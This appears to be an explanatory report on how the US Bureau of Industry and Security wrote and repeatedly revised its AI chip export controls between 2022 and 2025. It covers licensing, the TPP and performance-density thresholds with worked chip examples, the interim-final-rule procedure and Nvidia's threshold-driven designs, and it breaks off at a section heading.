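# How the United States rewrote its AI chip export rules from 2022 to 2025, and what the rewriting shows

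## How US chip export controls work and how they can change without notice

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government licence before shipping the most powerful AI chips to China and certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces most export controls, introduced them on 7 October 2022. The controls set thresholds for computing speed, and chips below them usually don't need a licence. BIS revised the thresholds and the rules around them in October 2023, April 2024, December 2024 and January 2025. In November 2026, it repealed most of one of the January 2025 rules, eighteen months after announcing that it would not enforce that rule.

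This frequent rewriting raises the question of whether the thresholds fell behind each new generation of chips. It also raises the question of how much the revisions, apart from the controls themselves, burdened the companies that had to follow the rules and the officials who had to enforce them. The answers depend on how the licensing system works and how few steps BIS needs to turn an internal decision into a binding rule for exporters.

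### The licensing system

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to control "dual-use" items, which are goods, software and technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses. In its October 2022 rule, BIS argued that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, plan military operations and run surveillance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). It added that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, made restricted uses harder to spot. There is a case for controlling the product itself if sellers cannot reliably tell harmless buyers from military ones.

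An exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character code. Advanced computing chips fall under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. A companion entry, 4A090, covers computers and circuit assemblies that contain such chips. Each entry gives technical parameters and one or more "reasons for control". The reason and the destination together determine whether the exporter needs a licence. In October 2022 a chip in 3A090 needed a licence for China under the "regional stability" control, and for Iran, Syria and North Korea under the "anti-terrorism" control. A less powerful chip in another new category, 3A991.p, was controlled only for anti-terrorism, so its classification alone did not mean it needed a licence for China. Later rules added more destinations. They often refer to Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of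 countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

A licence requirement can also depend on the buyer or the intended use. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters need extra licences to supply. The October 2022 rule also required a licence for specified items that the exporter knew would go into a Chinese supercomputer. Licence exceptions let certain shipments go ahead without an application.

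When a company applies for a license, officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State review the case. If they disagree, they can escalate it through several committees, as far as the President. An executive order requires BIS to decide within 90 days or refer the case to a higher level, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

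The outcome of an application depends heavily on the review policy attached to the license requirement. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant produces enough evidence to overcome the presumption. Most applications to send 3A090 chips to China fell under that policy from the start. Case-by-case review has no such presumption. BIS can move a product from one policy to the other without changing the threshold, and the choice of policy affects whether companies apply at all. BIS moved some chips bound for China to case-by-case review in a rule printed in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, and expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

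Many advanced chips are made outside the United States, so a rule that covered only American exports would miss them. Foreign direct product rules extend US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. The rule that BIS wrote for advanced chips in October 2022 has a product test and a destination test, and a chip must meet both to be covered. A chip meets the product test if it reaches the 3A090 parameters and is either the direct product of specified US technology or software, or made in a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. It meets the destination test if the seller knows that it is going to China, or into a computer or other equipment going there. A chip made in Taiwan with the specified US technology can therefore need a BIS licence to be shipped to Shanghai, even if no American company takes part in the sale. BIS had used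 the same kind of rule against the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

### What the rules measure

Computing speed comes first. Engineers count it in operations per second, an operation being one elementary step such as an addition or a multiplication, and the rules use units of a trillion operations per second, or TOPS. A raw count would mislead, because an operation on long numbers does more work than one on short numbers. The rules therefore multiply the speed by the bit length, the number of binary digits in the longest input or output of the operation. The October 2022 threshold was 4,800 on this scale, and a chip could reach it in more than one way:

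600 TOPS × 8 bits = 4,800

300 TOPS × 16 bits = 4,800

If a chip runs at different speeds for different bit lengths, BIS uses the highest product of speed and bit length. The figure is a theoretical maximum that assumes every part of the chip is working at once, and BIS takes it to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. In October 2023, BIS refined the measure and named it total processing performance (TPP).

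Interconnect bandwidth is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, measured in gigabytes per second. Developers train large AI models on many chips at once, and the chips have to share intermediate results, so slow connections can limit the group's performance even when each chip is fast. The October 2022 rule set the threshold at 600 gigabytes per second, adding up traffic in both directions but excluding traffic to the chip's working memory.

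Memory bandwidth measures that excluded traffic. It is the speed at which a chip reads and writes its memory. A processor that waits for data wastes its computing speed, so designers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. Two chips with the same TPP can perform quite differently if one has faster memory. BIS's January 2026 rule therefore used both figures, offering case-by-case review only to chips below 21,000 TPP and below 6,500 gigabytes per second of total memory bandwidth.

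The last quantity is the area of silicon, in square millimetres. Dividing TPP by the applicable area gives performance density. Suppose a chip has a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres, and its designer splits it into two chips, each with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimetres. Neither smaller chip reaches a threshold of 4,800, but together they have the same computing power as the original. All three chips have a density of 6, so a density test can catch the smaller chips as well as the original. The law firm Wiley wrote in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* that the new test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip.

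### Why a rule can bind before anyone has commented on it

Most federal agencies make rules under the Administrative Procedure Act. An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, considers them, and then publishes a final rule that normally takes effect at least 30 days later. Anyone the rule affects gets advance notice and can point out mistakes while it is still a draft.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 freed BIS from this procedure. With narrow exceptions, section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts the government's functions under the export control law from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking and judicial review. Companies usually rely on the judicial review sections to ask a court to set a regulation aside. The President must still notify a Senate committee and a House committee in advance of proposed amendments to the EAR and explain them.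 In October 2022, BIS also cited the Administrative Procedure Act's own exemption for rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. Because the law did not require a proposed rule, BIS did not have to prepare the analysis of effects on small businesses that normally accompanies one.

BIS has mostly used this freedom to issue interim final rules, which take effect immediately or soon after release, and it collects comments afterwards. For example, BIS released the October 2022 rule on 7 October, and its controls on chipmaking equipment took effect that day, six days before the text appeared in the Federal Register. The controls on chips took effect on 21 October, and comments were not due until December.

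The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it acts quickly to prevent stockpiling. In its October 2023 chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS told a commenter who wanted longer lead times that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire key manufacturing equipment and hoard parts for future supercomputers. BIS had used proposed rules in an earlier reform, which moved military items from State Department control to its own. It explained that those items already needed licences, so buyers could not use a long comment period to stockpile them.

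The argument is sound for a rule that closes off a legal trade, but the exemption from notice also covers rules that loosen a control or clarify its wording, which give nobody a reason to hoard. The January 2026 rule, for example, relaxed the policy for some chips and took effect on the day of publication under the same section 4821. Secrecy also does not fully prevent stockpiling. The Congressional Research Service points out that new controls take time to develop and that companies may anticipate them, while temporary general licences, which BIS sometimes grants after a rule takes effect, can let some sales continue for longer.

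BIS can still seek advice before it issues a rule without notice. GAO reports that BIS began work on the first rule in the spring of 2022 and consulted other departments and an advisory committee with industry members. The public, however, could not read the text before it became law. BIS received 43 comments on the October 2022 rule, covering 78 topics, and answered many of them a year later in the rules that amended it. BIS says it chose the interim form partly because it expected unintended effects and wanted to be able to fix them. Some of the later revision therefore resulted from the method itself, because comments that would have improved a draft could only be used in the next rule.

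BIS can soften the effect of a sudden rule change by delaying when it takes effect or when companies must comply. Most of the October 2023 changes took effect after about 30 days. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, took legal effect on 13 January, but companies generally did not have to comply until 15 May, according to the legal news site JD Supra (2025).

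### The instruments, by weight and speed

Published rules and corrections carry the most legal weight because they change the text of the EAR for everyone. An "is informed" letter is also binding, but only on the company that receives it. Published answers to questions explain the text without changing it, and a press announcement carries the least legal weight. The faster measures mostly carry less weight. A letter or a press announcement can have practical effect within a day, and answers can follow a rule within days or weeks. A correction has to be drafted and published, and a major rule takes months.

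A rule called a "correction" can do more than fix errors. The one that BIS published on 4 April 2024 fixed "inadvertent errors" in the October 2023 rules and also made "additional clarifications", according to its summary, which Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) reproduces. Exporters therefore had to read it as closely as any other amendment.

BIS can create a binding duty most quickly with an "is informed" letter, in which it tells one company that it now needs a licence for named items, customers or destinations. Under the supercomputer and chipmaking provisions of October 2022, only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give or direct such a notice, which may be given orally, with a written version to follow within two working days. McPherson (2022), writing for the law firm Barnes Richardson, described how BIS had already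 used an older section on military end uses to restrict certain Nvidia and AMD chips in this way, weeks before the first public rule. In October 2023, BIS issued a public rule that gave the industry 30 days to comply, but it also sent Nvidia a notice that made the new requirements binding on that company immediately, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported.

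Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), including its published answers to frequent questions, matters because BIS also enforces the rules. BIS posted such answers after the October 2022 rule and updated them as needed. Guidance can come long after the rule it explains. On 31 May 2026 BIS stated that a licence requirement for advanced chips covers companies with headquarters in China even when their offices or data centres are elsewhere. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, dates that requirement to November 2023. In the same guidance, BIS told bona fide data-centre operators that, "until further notice", they need not stop using equipment they already had (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

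On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the AI Diffusion Rule's duties were to begin, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, but the text stayed in the EAR. A year later GAO concluded, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), that the press release was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send rules to Congress before they take effect, and Commerce had not done so. The law firm Pillsbury advised that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in force and that companies still faced some legal risk because violations have a five-year limitation period. Commerce formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule in an interim final rule of 19 November 2026, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced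 IC Design* (2026).

### The main rules from October 2022 to January 2025

The October 2023 revision came as two rules on the same day. One covered chips, and the other, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), covered the machines that make them.

| Date | Instrument | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Interim final rule | Created 3A090 and required licences for advanced chips bound for China |
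| 17 October 2023 | Interim final rule on advanced computing | Rewrote the chip test around TPP and performance density; added countries |
| 17 October 2023 | Interim final rule on chipmaking equipment | Revised the equipment controls of October 2022 |
| 4 April 2024 | Correction | Fixed errors in the October 2023 rules and clarified them |
| December 2024 | Interim final rule | Added controls on HBM and extended foreign direct product rules |
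| 15 January 2025 | Interim final rule (AI Diffusion Rule) | Set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled some AI model weights |
| January 2025 | Interim final rule (Foundry Due Diligence Rule) | Presumed that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.a unless the manufacturer can show otherwise |

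## October 2022 to September 2023: the first threshold and the questions it raised

The first US limits on AI chips came in private letters to Nvidia and AMD, two American chip designers. On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 chip or the forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong or Russia. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million, Prevent Completion of H100* (2022) quotes the notice that Nvidia gave investors a few days later. The requirement also applied to future Nvidia chips "roughly equivalent to the A100" and to computers built around the restricted chips, according to a timeline by the hardware news site Gamers Nexus. Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales. AMD also reported restrictions the same evening, according to Fortune (2022).

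BIS could send such a letter under section 744.21 of the EAR if it saw an unacceptable risk that goods would reach a military user in China, Russia or one of four other countries. *Trade Matters* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, noted that BIS rarely used this kind of letter. Companies that bought A100s and built them into servers had received no letter, so they could keep selling those servers to commercial customers in China until BIS wrote a rule that applied to all companies.

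Three weeks after the letter to Nvidia, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan announced a new goal for export controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies*, Sullivan (2022) told a technology conference that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors in certain key technologies. For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He also argued that the controls on Russia earlier that year had shown that export restrictions could wear down an adversary's military capabilities over time.

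Under the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead, officials had to raise the limit whenever a new generation of chips arrived, so that older chips became exportable. Sullivan's aim of keeping the largest possible lead let them leave the limit alone while the best chips improved and the gap widened. In principle, his policy needed less revision, provided that the limit measured the right things. But it gave officials no obvious point at which to stop lowering the limit, since they would have a reason to lower it whenever a chip just below it turned out to be useful to China's military.

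Kendler (2022), the assistant secretary for export administration, cited Sullivan when she presented the October rule in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* and said the rule was meant to achieve that larger lead. She also said BIS had written the chip and supercomputer controls to cover only the most advanced products "that exist today".

### The two-part test and the A100

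On 7 October 2022, BIS released a public rule that covered the same chips no matter who sold them. Its new entry, 3A090, applied only to chips that met two conditions at once:

- Its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second.
- Its speed in TOPS, multiplied by the bit length, came to at least 4,800.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's first condition covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the specified transfer rate, so a seller couldn't avoid the control by using software to switch off connections that a buyer could switch back on. For the second condition, exporters had to add up the speeds of all the computing units on the chip, including the simple units that multiply and add numbers for neural networks. Analog units counted as 8-bit units.

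Nvidia's published specifications for the A100 give 312 TOPS at 16 bits and 624 TOPS at 8 bits. Both lead to the same result:

312 TOPS × 16 bits = 4,992

624 TOPS × 8 bits = 4,992

Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. Those speeds would give 9,984, but BIS told exporters to use the figures for dense calculations, which include every number. By that measure, the A100 was 4% above the computing limit. Its NVLink connections to other Nvidia chips carry 600 gigabytes per second in total. That alone reaches the transfer limit, and the connection to the server's main processor adds another 64. The August letter had already used the A100 as its benchmark, so BIS probably based both limits on that chip.

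The A100 needed a licence for China because it met both conditions. The table compares it with three hypothetical chips.

| Chip | Speed × bit length | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Covered by 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A100 with slower links | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 400 | No |
| A100 with slower processors | 290 × 16 = 4,640 | 600 | No |
| Chip ten times as fast as the A100, with slower links | 3,120 × 16 = 49,920 | 400 | No |

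The extra 64 gigabytes per second for the server connection would not change any of these results.

As the last row shows, the rule set no upper limit on computing speed for a chip with slow enough links. Kendler described the targeted chips as both very fast and able to send information to other chips very quickly, the combination that helps most in training large models. But slow links matter much less for work that fits on one or a few chips, which includes running many models after training. Developers can also reorganise some training work so that chips exchange less data.

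BIS used the same kinds of measurement in 3A991.p, the lower category that did not by itself require a licence for China, but a chip had to reach only one of the two limits, either 8 TOPS (not multiplied by bit length) or 150 gigabytes per second. A designer could therefore make a chip much easier to export by bringing it just below one of the 3A090 limits, which moved it into 3A991.p.

Slowing the links between chips usually hurt customers less than slowing the processors, because slower links reduce performance only when chips work together, while slower processors reduce it on every task. Nvidia slowed the links on the A800, which appeared in November 2022, about a month after the rule, and on the H800, which followed in March 2023.

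### Supercomputers, foreign factories and Chinese designs

A chip outside 3A090 could still need a licence if it was going into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. The A100 has a published peak of 19.5 trillion 64-bit calculations per second, so about 5,100 of the chips would reach the 64-bit threshold.

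The control covered specified items that the seller knew would help to build, run, maintain or repair such a machine. No licence exceptions applied, and BIS would normally refuse applications. Sellers might also be unable to tell whether a computer met the definition, since a customer might publish its speed but not its physical size. Kendler advised exporters in that position to ask BIS whether the control applied.

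Besides the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a second one for foreign-made items going into Chinese supercomputers. It also expanded an existing rule to require US licences for a wider range of foreign-made goods going to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. These included seven national supercomputing centres, the chip designer Phytium and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

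BIS also required licences for some technology leaving China. A company based in China that used American software to design a chip meeting the 3A090 limits needed a US licence to send the design to a foreign factory for production. BIS said that Chinese-designed chips had previously ended up supporting China's military, and it advised foreign factories to check for the licence. A factory that used a design exported without one could break US rules itself. BIS published a model certificate that suppliers could use to state whether their goods fell under the advanced-chip rule, but warned that it was not a complete check.

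Licence exceptions still let companies repair restricted chips and update software on them if the chips had gone to China lawfully and were not in a supercomputer. BIS expected the whole rule to produce about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, about 1,600 of them from the new chip entries. This estimate covers the work created by the controls themselves, not by later revisions to them.

### The staggered start

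BIS released all of this in one document, but the parts took effect on different dates.

| Date | What began or ended |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Controls on chipmaking equipment and on supplies for advanced chip factories in China began |
| 12 October 2022 | Limits on Americans' support for advanced chipmaking in China began |
| 21 October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and supercomputers, and the new foreign direct product rules, began |
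| 7 November 2022 | Protection for certain shipments already on their way ended |
| 12 December 2022 | Public comments were due |
| 7 April 2023 | The temporary licence for supply-chain work in China was due to expire |

Many companies sent chips to China for assembly, testing or distribution and then sold them elsewhere. Without the temporary licence, they would have needed individual licences for chips that no Chinese customer would receive. BIS let them continue for almost six months, as long as they were headquartered outside China and certain other countries and the goods were not for final use in China.

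The clause protecting shipments already under way fitted the staggered dates less well. It covered goods that were on a dock or travelling to a port on 7 October, provided they were exported by 7 November. But the chip controls did not begin until 21 October. Read literally, the clause did not protect a crate of A100 servers that arrived at the dock on 15 October and was still there when the controls began, though an exporter could easily have assumed that it did.

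### The briefing of 13 October

Exporters had submitted more than 100 questions by the time BIS held a public briefing on 13 October, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register. Kendler answered some of them and promised written answers to others on a rolling basis. One questioner asked for a technical contact who could explain terms the rule left undefined. Kendler told exporters to raise such points in their formal comments and said the rule also listed an email address for questions.

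Some of her answers restated the rule in plainer language, which probably saved exporters some time but did not change which shipments needed a licence. She explained that the controls depended on a chip's technical measurements, so BIS did not need to define artificial intelligence. She also confirmed that a chip was not exempt from the new restrictions just because it belonged to another category on the control list. For example, a chip classified for its encryption functions would keep that classification but still need a licence for China if it reached the 3A090 limits.

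Other answers settled points on which companies could reasonably have disagreed, including one about the temporary licence. Many firms that package and test chips in China are Chinese-owned, and a questioner asked whether the licence depended on the headquarters of the company sending the chips or of the company doing the work. Kendler said it depended on the company sending them. A US chip designer could therefore keep using a Chinese-owned testing company during the transition if the chips were not going to a customer in China and no other licence requirement applied. Under the other reading, the designer would have had to find a new supplier or apply for a licence within days.

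The new restrictions on supplying Chinese factories that make advanced chips raised a similar question. Kendler said that a factory counted only if it produced chips at the restricted technology level. The control did not cover later steps done elsewhere that did not change that level. This mattered to companies supplying packaging and testing plants, which handle advanced chips without making the circuits on them.

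A questioner raised the August letters, noting that Nvidia and AMD had named the A100, H100, MI250 and MI250X as restricted chips, while companies that built those chips into computers had received no letters. Kendler would not comment on whether BIS had sent any letters, but she said 21 October would be the last day to ship computers containing 3A090 chips to China without a licence. Computer makers therefore had eight more days, on top of the almost seven weeks since the letter to Nvidia, to sell machines containing chips that Nvidia and AMD already needed a licence to ship to China.

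The exact deadline was also unclear. BIS had added the new entries "effective on" 21 October, which would normally mean that a computer leaving that day needed a licence. Kendler's answer suggests that it did not need one, but a careful exporter would have shipped by 20 October.

Kendler's account of licensing policy differed from the rule in a more important way. In the rule, BIS said that once the temporary licence expired, it would review applications for supply-chain work under the general policy for the new controls, which meant a presumption of denial in most cases. At the briefing, Kendler said that BIS would review them case by case. This was a big difference for a company deciding whether to move its testing out of China before April 2023. The rule carried more legal weight, but the briefing was more recent and came from the official responsible for export administration.

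Kendler said that many questions about chip factories and multinational companies depended on the details of each case, and that BIS would address them in its written answers. BIS kept adding to those answers, so even an exporter who had read the rule carefully in October 2022 had to keep checking for new explanations while the text stayed the same.

### Macau and the Middle East

BIS also changed where the controls applied. In answer to a question at the October briefing, Kendler said that Hong Kong had the same licence requirements as mainland China but Macau did not, and she told exporters to watch for warning signs. Macau, like Hong Kong, is a Chinese territory with its own customs system, so a buyer could have used an address there to get chips meant for the mainland.

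BIS extended the controls to Macau in January 2023. In August 2022, Nvidia had described the restrictions as covering "China (including Hong Kong)" and Russia. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2023), for the year that ended on 29 January, listed China, Hong Kong, Macau and Russia. Kendler's answer at the briefing had been correct three months earlier, but the new rule made it wrong, and exporters could no longer rely on it.

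In a less visible expansion between May and July 2023, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send some A100 and H100 products to certain customers and other regions, including some countries in the Middle East. Fox Business's *Biden administration restricting Nvidia’s sales of AI chips to some countries* quotes the company's disclosure, which did not name the countries.

Nvidia disclosed the new requirement in a quarterly filing dated 28 August 2023 and gave no reason for it, according to Arab News' *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia to some Middle East countries*. The quarter had ended on 30 July, so the requirement must have existed for at least four weeks before the public learned of it. Nvidia had disclosed the August 2022 letter within five days and named the chips and countries affected.

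The sales at stake were probably modest. Of Nvidia's $13.5 billion in revenue that quarter, about 13.9%, or $1.9 billion, came from all countries other than the United States, China and Taiwan, and the Middle East accounted for only part of that. The restriction also caused a problem for buyers, who could not look it up in the EAR because BIS had not put it there. A data-centre company in the Gulf that wanted to order A100s had to ask Nvidia, and another supplier of the same chips might not have received the same instructions.

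BIS's next public rule, on 17 October 2023, covered many of these destinations, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia (2023) told investors that day that the A800 and H800 were among the chips that would now need a licence.

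## October 2023 to November 2024: a new test for chips, then corrections to it

Nvidia's A800 and H800 showed that a designer could take a chip out of the October 2022 control by slowing its links to other chips, without changing its processors. BIS responded on 17 October 2023 with a new test for 3A090. Exporters no longer had to consider the speed of the links, but had to calculate how much computing a chip could do and how much silicon it used.

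### Why BIS changed what it measured

In the preamble to the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote that it had learned from continued study of the controls that some uncontrolled chips "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. The preamble did not name those chips. Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated* reports that administration officials named the A800 and H800 in a briefing for reporters and said a new performance density threshold would capture them.

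Removing the condition on links was enough to cover those two chips, because their computing figures were already above 4,800. BIS did not need the density threshold for them.

BIS added density to address a different workaround, in which buyers replace a restricted chip with several small ones. One official called these "chiplet workarounds", after the small pieces of silicon that manufacturers can join to act as a larger chip.

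BIS gave no reason for dropping the transfer-rate condition, and one passage of the preamble contradicts the change. A commenter had asked how to add up a chip's transfer rate, and BIS replied that it "retains this parameter" in the revised 3A090. But the revised entry contains no transfer rate, which remained only in the lower category, 3A991.p. Exporters had to follow the entry itself, but anyone who relied on the reply would have applied a condition that no longer existed. BIS did not address the contradiction when it corrected the rule six months later.

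BIS probably dropped the limit on link speed because it thought the A800's links, a third slower than the A100's, made little difference to training, as the remark about nearly comparable training suggests. It could have lowered the limit from 600 gigabytes per second to 300, but designers could then have made chips with links just under 300.

BIS was still interested in links as a possible basis for exempting chips. It asked the public to propose hardware that would stop a controlled chip from joining a very large group. In its example, up to 256 AI processors could exchange data freely with one another, but data flowing into the group, out of it, or both would be limited to 1 gigabyte per second. Each device would hold a secret key in tamper-proof silicon to prove that it belonged to the group. Nvidia's slower links had limited the connection speed of each chip without limiting how many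 chips a buyer could connect.

### The formulas and the four limits

Commenters had complained that they could not reliably calculate the October 2022 figure, partly because BIS had never defined an "operation". The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed. It considered writing a practical guide with its technical advisory committee, then decided to rewrite the measure:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

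Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, that a chip can theoretically perform. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic step in running or training a neural network. The industry counts this step as two operations on its data sheets, so the formula doubles MacTOPS. A chip that performs 150 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16, or 4,800. As before, exporters add up the performance of all the processing units on the chip and use the bit length that gives the highest TPP.

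BIS also stopped counting the output when determining bit length, which now depends only on the inputs to the multiplication. AI chips often multiply 8-bit numbers and keep the running total in 32 bits. Someone who took the old wording literally could have multiplied by 32 instead of 8 and got a result four times as high.

The applicable die area is the total area, in square millimetres, of the logic silicon made with non-planar transistors, the raised, three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips. Silicon with older, flat transistors doesn't count, so a designer can't lower the density by attaching a large, cheap piece of it.

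BIS then set four limits, and a chip has to meet only one of them to fall under 3A090.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | At least 2,400 but less than 4,800 | At least 1.6 but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | At least 3.2 but less than 5.92 |

Paragraph a covers the chips that worried BIS most. Paragraph b covers less powerful chips that a buyer with enough money could still use to train large AI systems. The two overlap slightly, because 3A090.b.2 has no upper limit on TPP. A chip with a TPP of 5,000 and a density of 4 meets both 3A090.a.1 and 3A090.b.2. The overlap makes no practical difference for data-centre chips, because BIS did not extend paragraph b's lighter treatment to any that also met paragraph a.

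BIS does not explain the figure of 5.92 in the preamble. A chip with a TPP of exactly 4,800 has that density if its silicon measures about 811 square millimetres, which was close to the size of Nvidia's largest AI chips. So BIS may have taken the density of a full-sized chip at the original limit and applied it to smaller ones.

### Four chips under the new test

Nvidia's data sheet lists the A800 at 624 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. Nvidia already counts each multiply-accumulate step as two operations, so the figure should not be doubled. The die measures 826 square millimetres.

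TPP: 624 × 8 = 4,992

Performance density: 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04

The A800 therefore meets 3A090.a.1 on computing power and 3A090.a.2 on density. Its links carry 400 gigabytes per second, but link speed no longer affects whether a chip is controlled.

The RTX 4090 is a graphics card that Nvidia sells to gamers. It performs about 661 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, and its chip measures about 609 square millimetres.

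TPP: 661 × 8 = 5,288

Performance density: 5,288 ÷ 609 = 8.7

This chip also meets 3A090.a.1. The October 2022 rule did not cover it because it lacked the fast links of a data-centre chip. BIS brought this gaming product under control by dropping the requirement for fast links.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS published the new limits. It performs 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits on 814 square millimetres of silicon.

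TPP: 296 × 8 = 2,368

Performance density: 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91

The H20 falls 32 points, or just over 1%, short of the 2,400 needed for 3A090.b.1. It has enough computing power for 3A090.b.2, but its density is below the required 3.2. No licence requirement applied to it under 3A090 until BIS sent Nvidia a letter in April 2025.

The H20's density is low because Nvidia used the same large piece of silicon as in the H100 and disabled much of its computing capacity, but the unused parts still count towards the area. The formulas also don't include the speed of a chip's links or memory. The H20's links run at 900 gigabytes per second, 50% faster than the A100's, and its memory runs at about 4,000 gigabytes per second.

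An invented chip shows more clearly what density adds. Suppose it has a TPP of 2,000 and measures 250 square millimetres. A limit of 4,800 on TPP alone would leave it uncontrolled, and a buyer could combine three of them for a total of 6,000, more than an A100. Its density is 8, so 3A090.a.2 covers it. The designer could spread the same computing power over more silicon:

| Area of the invented chip (mm²) | TPP | Performance density | Result |
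|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2,000 | 8.0 | 3A090.a |
| 500 | 2,000 | 4.0 | 3A090.b |
| 700 | 2,000 | 2.9 | Outside 3A090 |

The last version falls outside the rule, but it needs almost three times as much advanced silicon for the same work. Because that silicon is expensive, the density test makes the workaround more costly without ruling it out. The rule also has a minimum TPP, so a chip with a TPP of 1,590 is outside 3A090 at any density, and four of them together would exceed the TPP of an A100.

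Nvidia planned two smaller data-centre chips for China along similar lines. The L20 had a TPP of 1,912 and a density of about 3.1, just under the 3.2 in 3A090.b.2. The L2 had a TPP of 1,544, just under the TPP floor. The H20, L20 and L2 suggest that Nvidia used the published figures as design limits.

### Gaming chips and the notification exception

The new limits would have covered many chips used in games consoles, cars and laptops, and BIS did not want the limits to cover more and more ordinary products over time. It therefore added a note that excludes a chip from 3A090 if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres and its TPP is below 4,800.

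For some of the remaining chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). An exporter using it tells BIS about a planned shipment at least 25 days ahead and doesn't need a licence unless BIS objects. Under the October 2023 rule, a shipment to China fell into one of four groups:

| Chip | What the exporter needed |
|---|---|
| Data-centre chip in 3A090.a | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
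| Data-centre chip in 3A090.b | Notification under NAC |
| Other chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more | Notification under NAC |
| Other chip with a TPP below 4,800 | Neither, under 3A090 |

The A800 belonged in the first group and the RTX 4090 in the third. Nvidia could have asked to sell the RTX 4090 in China under the exception, or it could make a slower card. At the end of December 2023 it released a slower one there, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. Its density was still well above 5.92, but density didn't matter for a gaming card with a TPP below 4,800.

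Under the wording "designed or marketed", a chip's treatment depends a good deal on how the seller describes it. Two chips with the same TPP of 4,000 and the same density can be treated differently because one maker advertises its chip for servers and the other for games. BIS recognised this problem and asked for comments on a more specific definition.

An exporter submits a NAC notification through the same online system as a licence application, and BIS reviews it with the other export control agencies. On the 25th day the system gives the exporter either a confirmation number or a refusal, and a refused exporter has to apply for a licence. The exception does not cover exports to military users or to anyone for whom another part of the EAR requires a licence. One of the new controls on companies headquartered in China is exempt from this second limit, so a licence requirement under that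 control alone does not rule out the exception. According to Export Compliance Daily, an official described the procedure as a faster way to deal with "gray-zone" chips than full licensing.

BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year but had received only 66 by late 2024, about a year after the exception began. Exporters may have found few Chinese buyers for chips in the middle band, or they may not have wanted to build a business on a permission that BIS could refuse. Nvidia's designs also suggest a third reason, which is that a company did not need to notify BIS if it could keep its chips just below the paragraph b thresholds.

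BIS also received fewer licence applications in the first year of the October 2022 rule than the 1,700 a year it had forecast, though the preamble doesn't give the actual number. It expected the new licence requirements to add about 200.

### More countries, and a test based on headquarters

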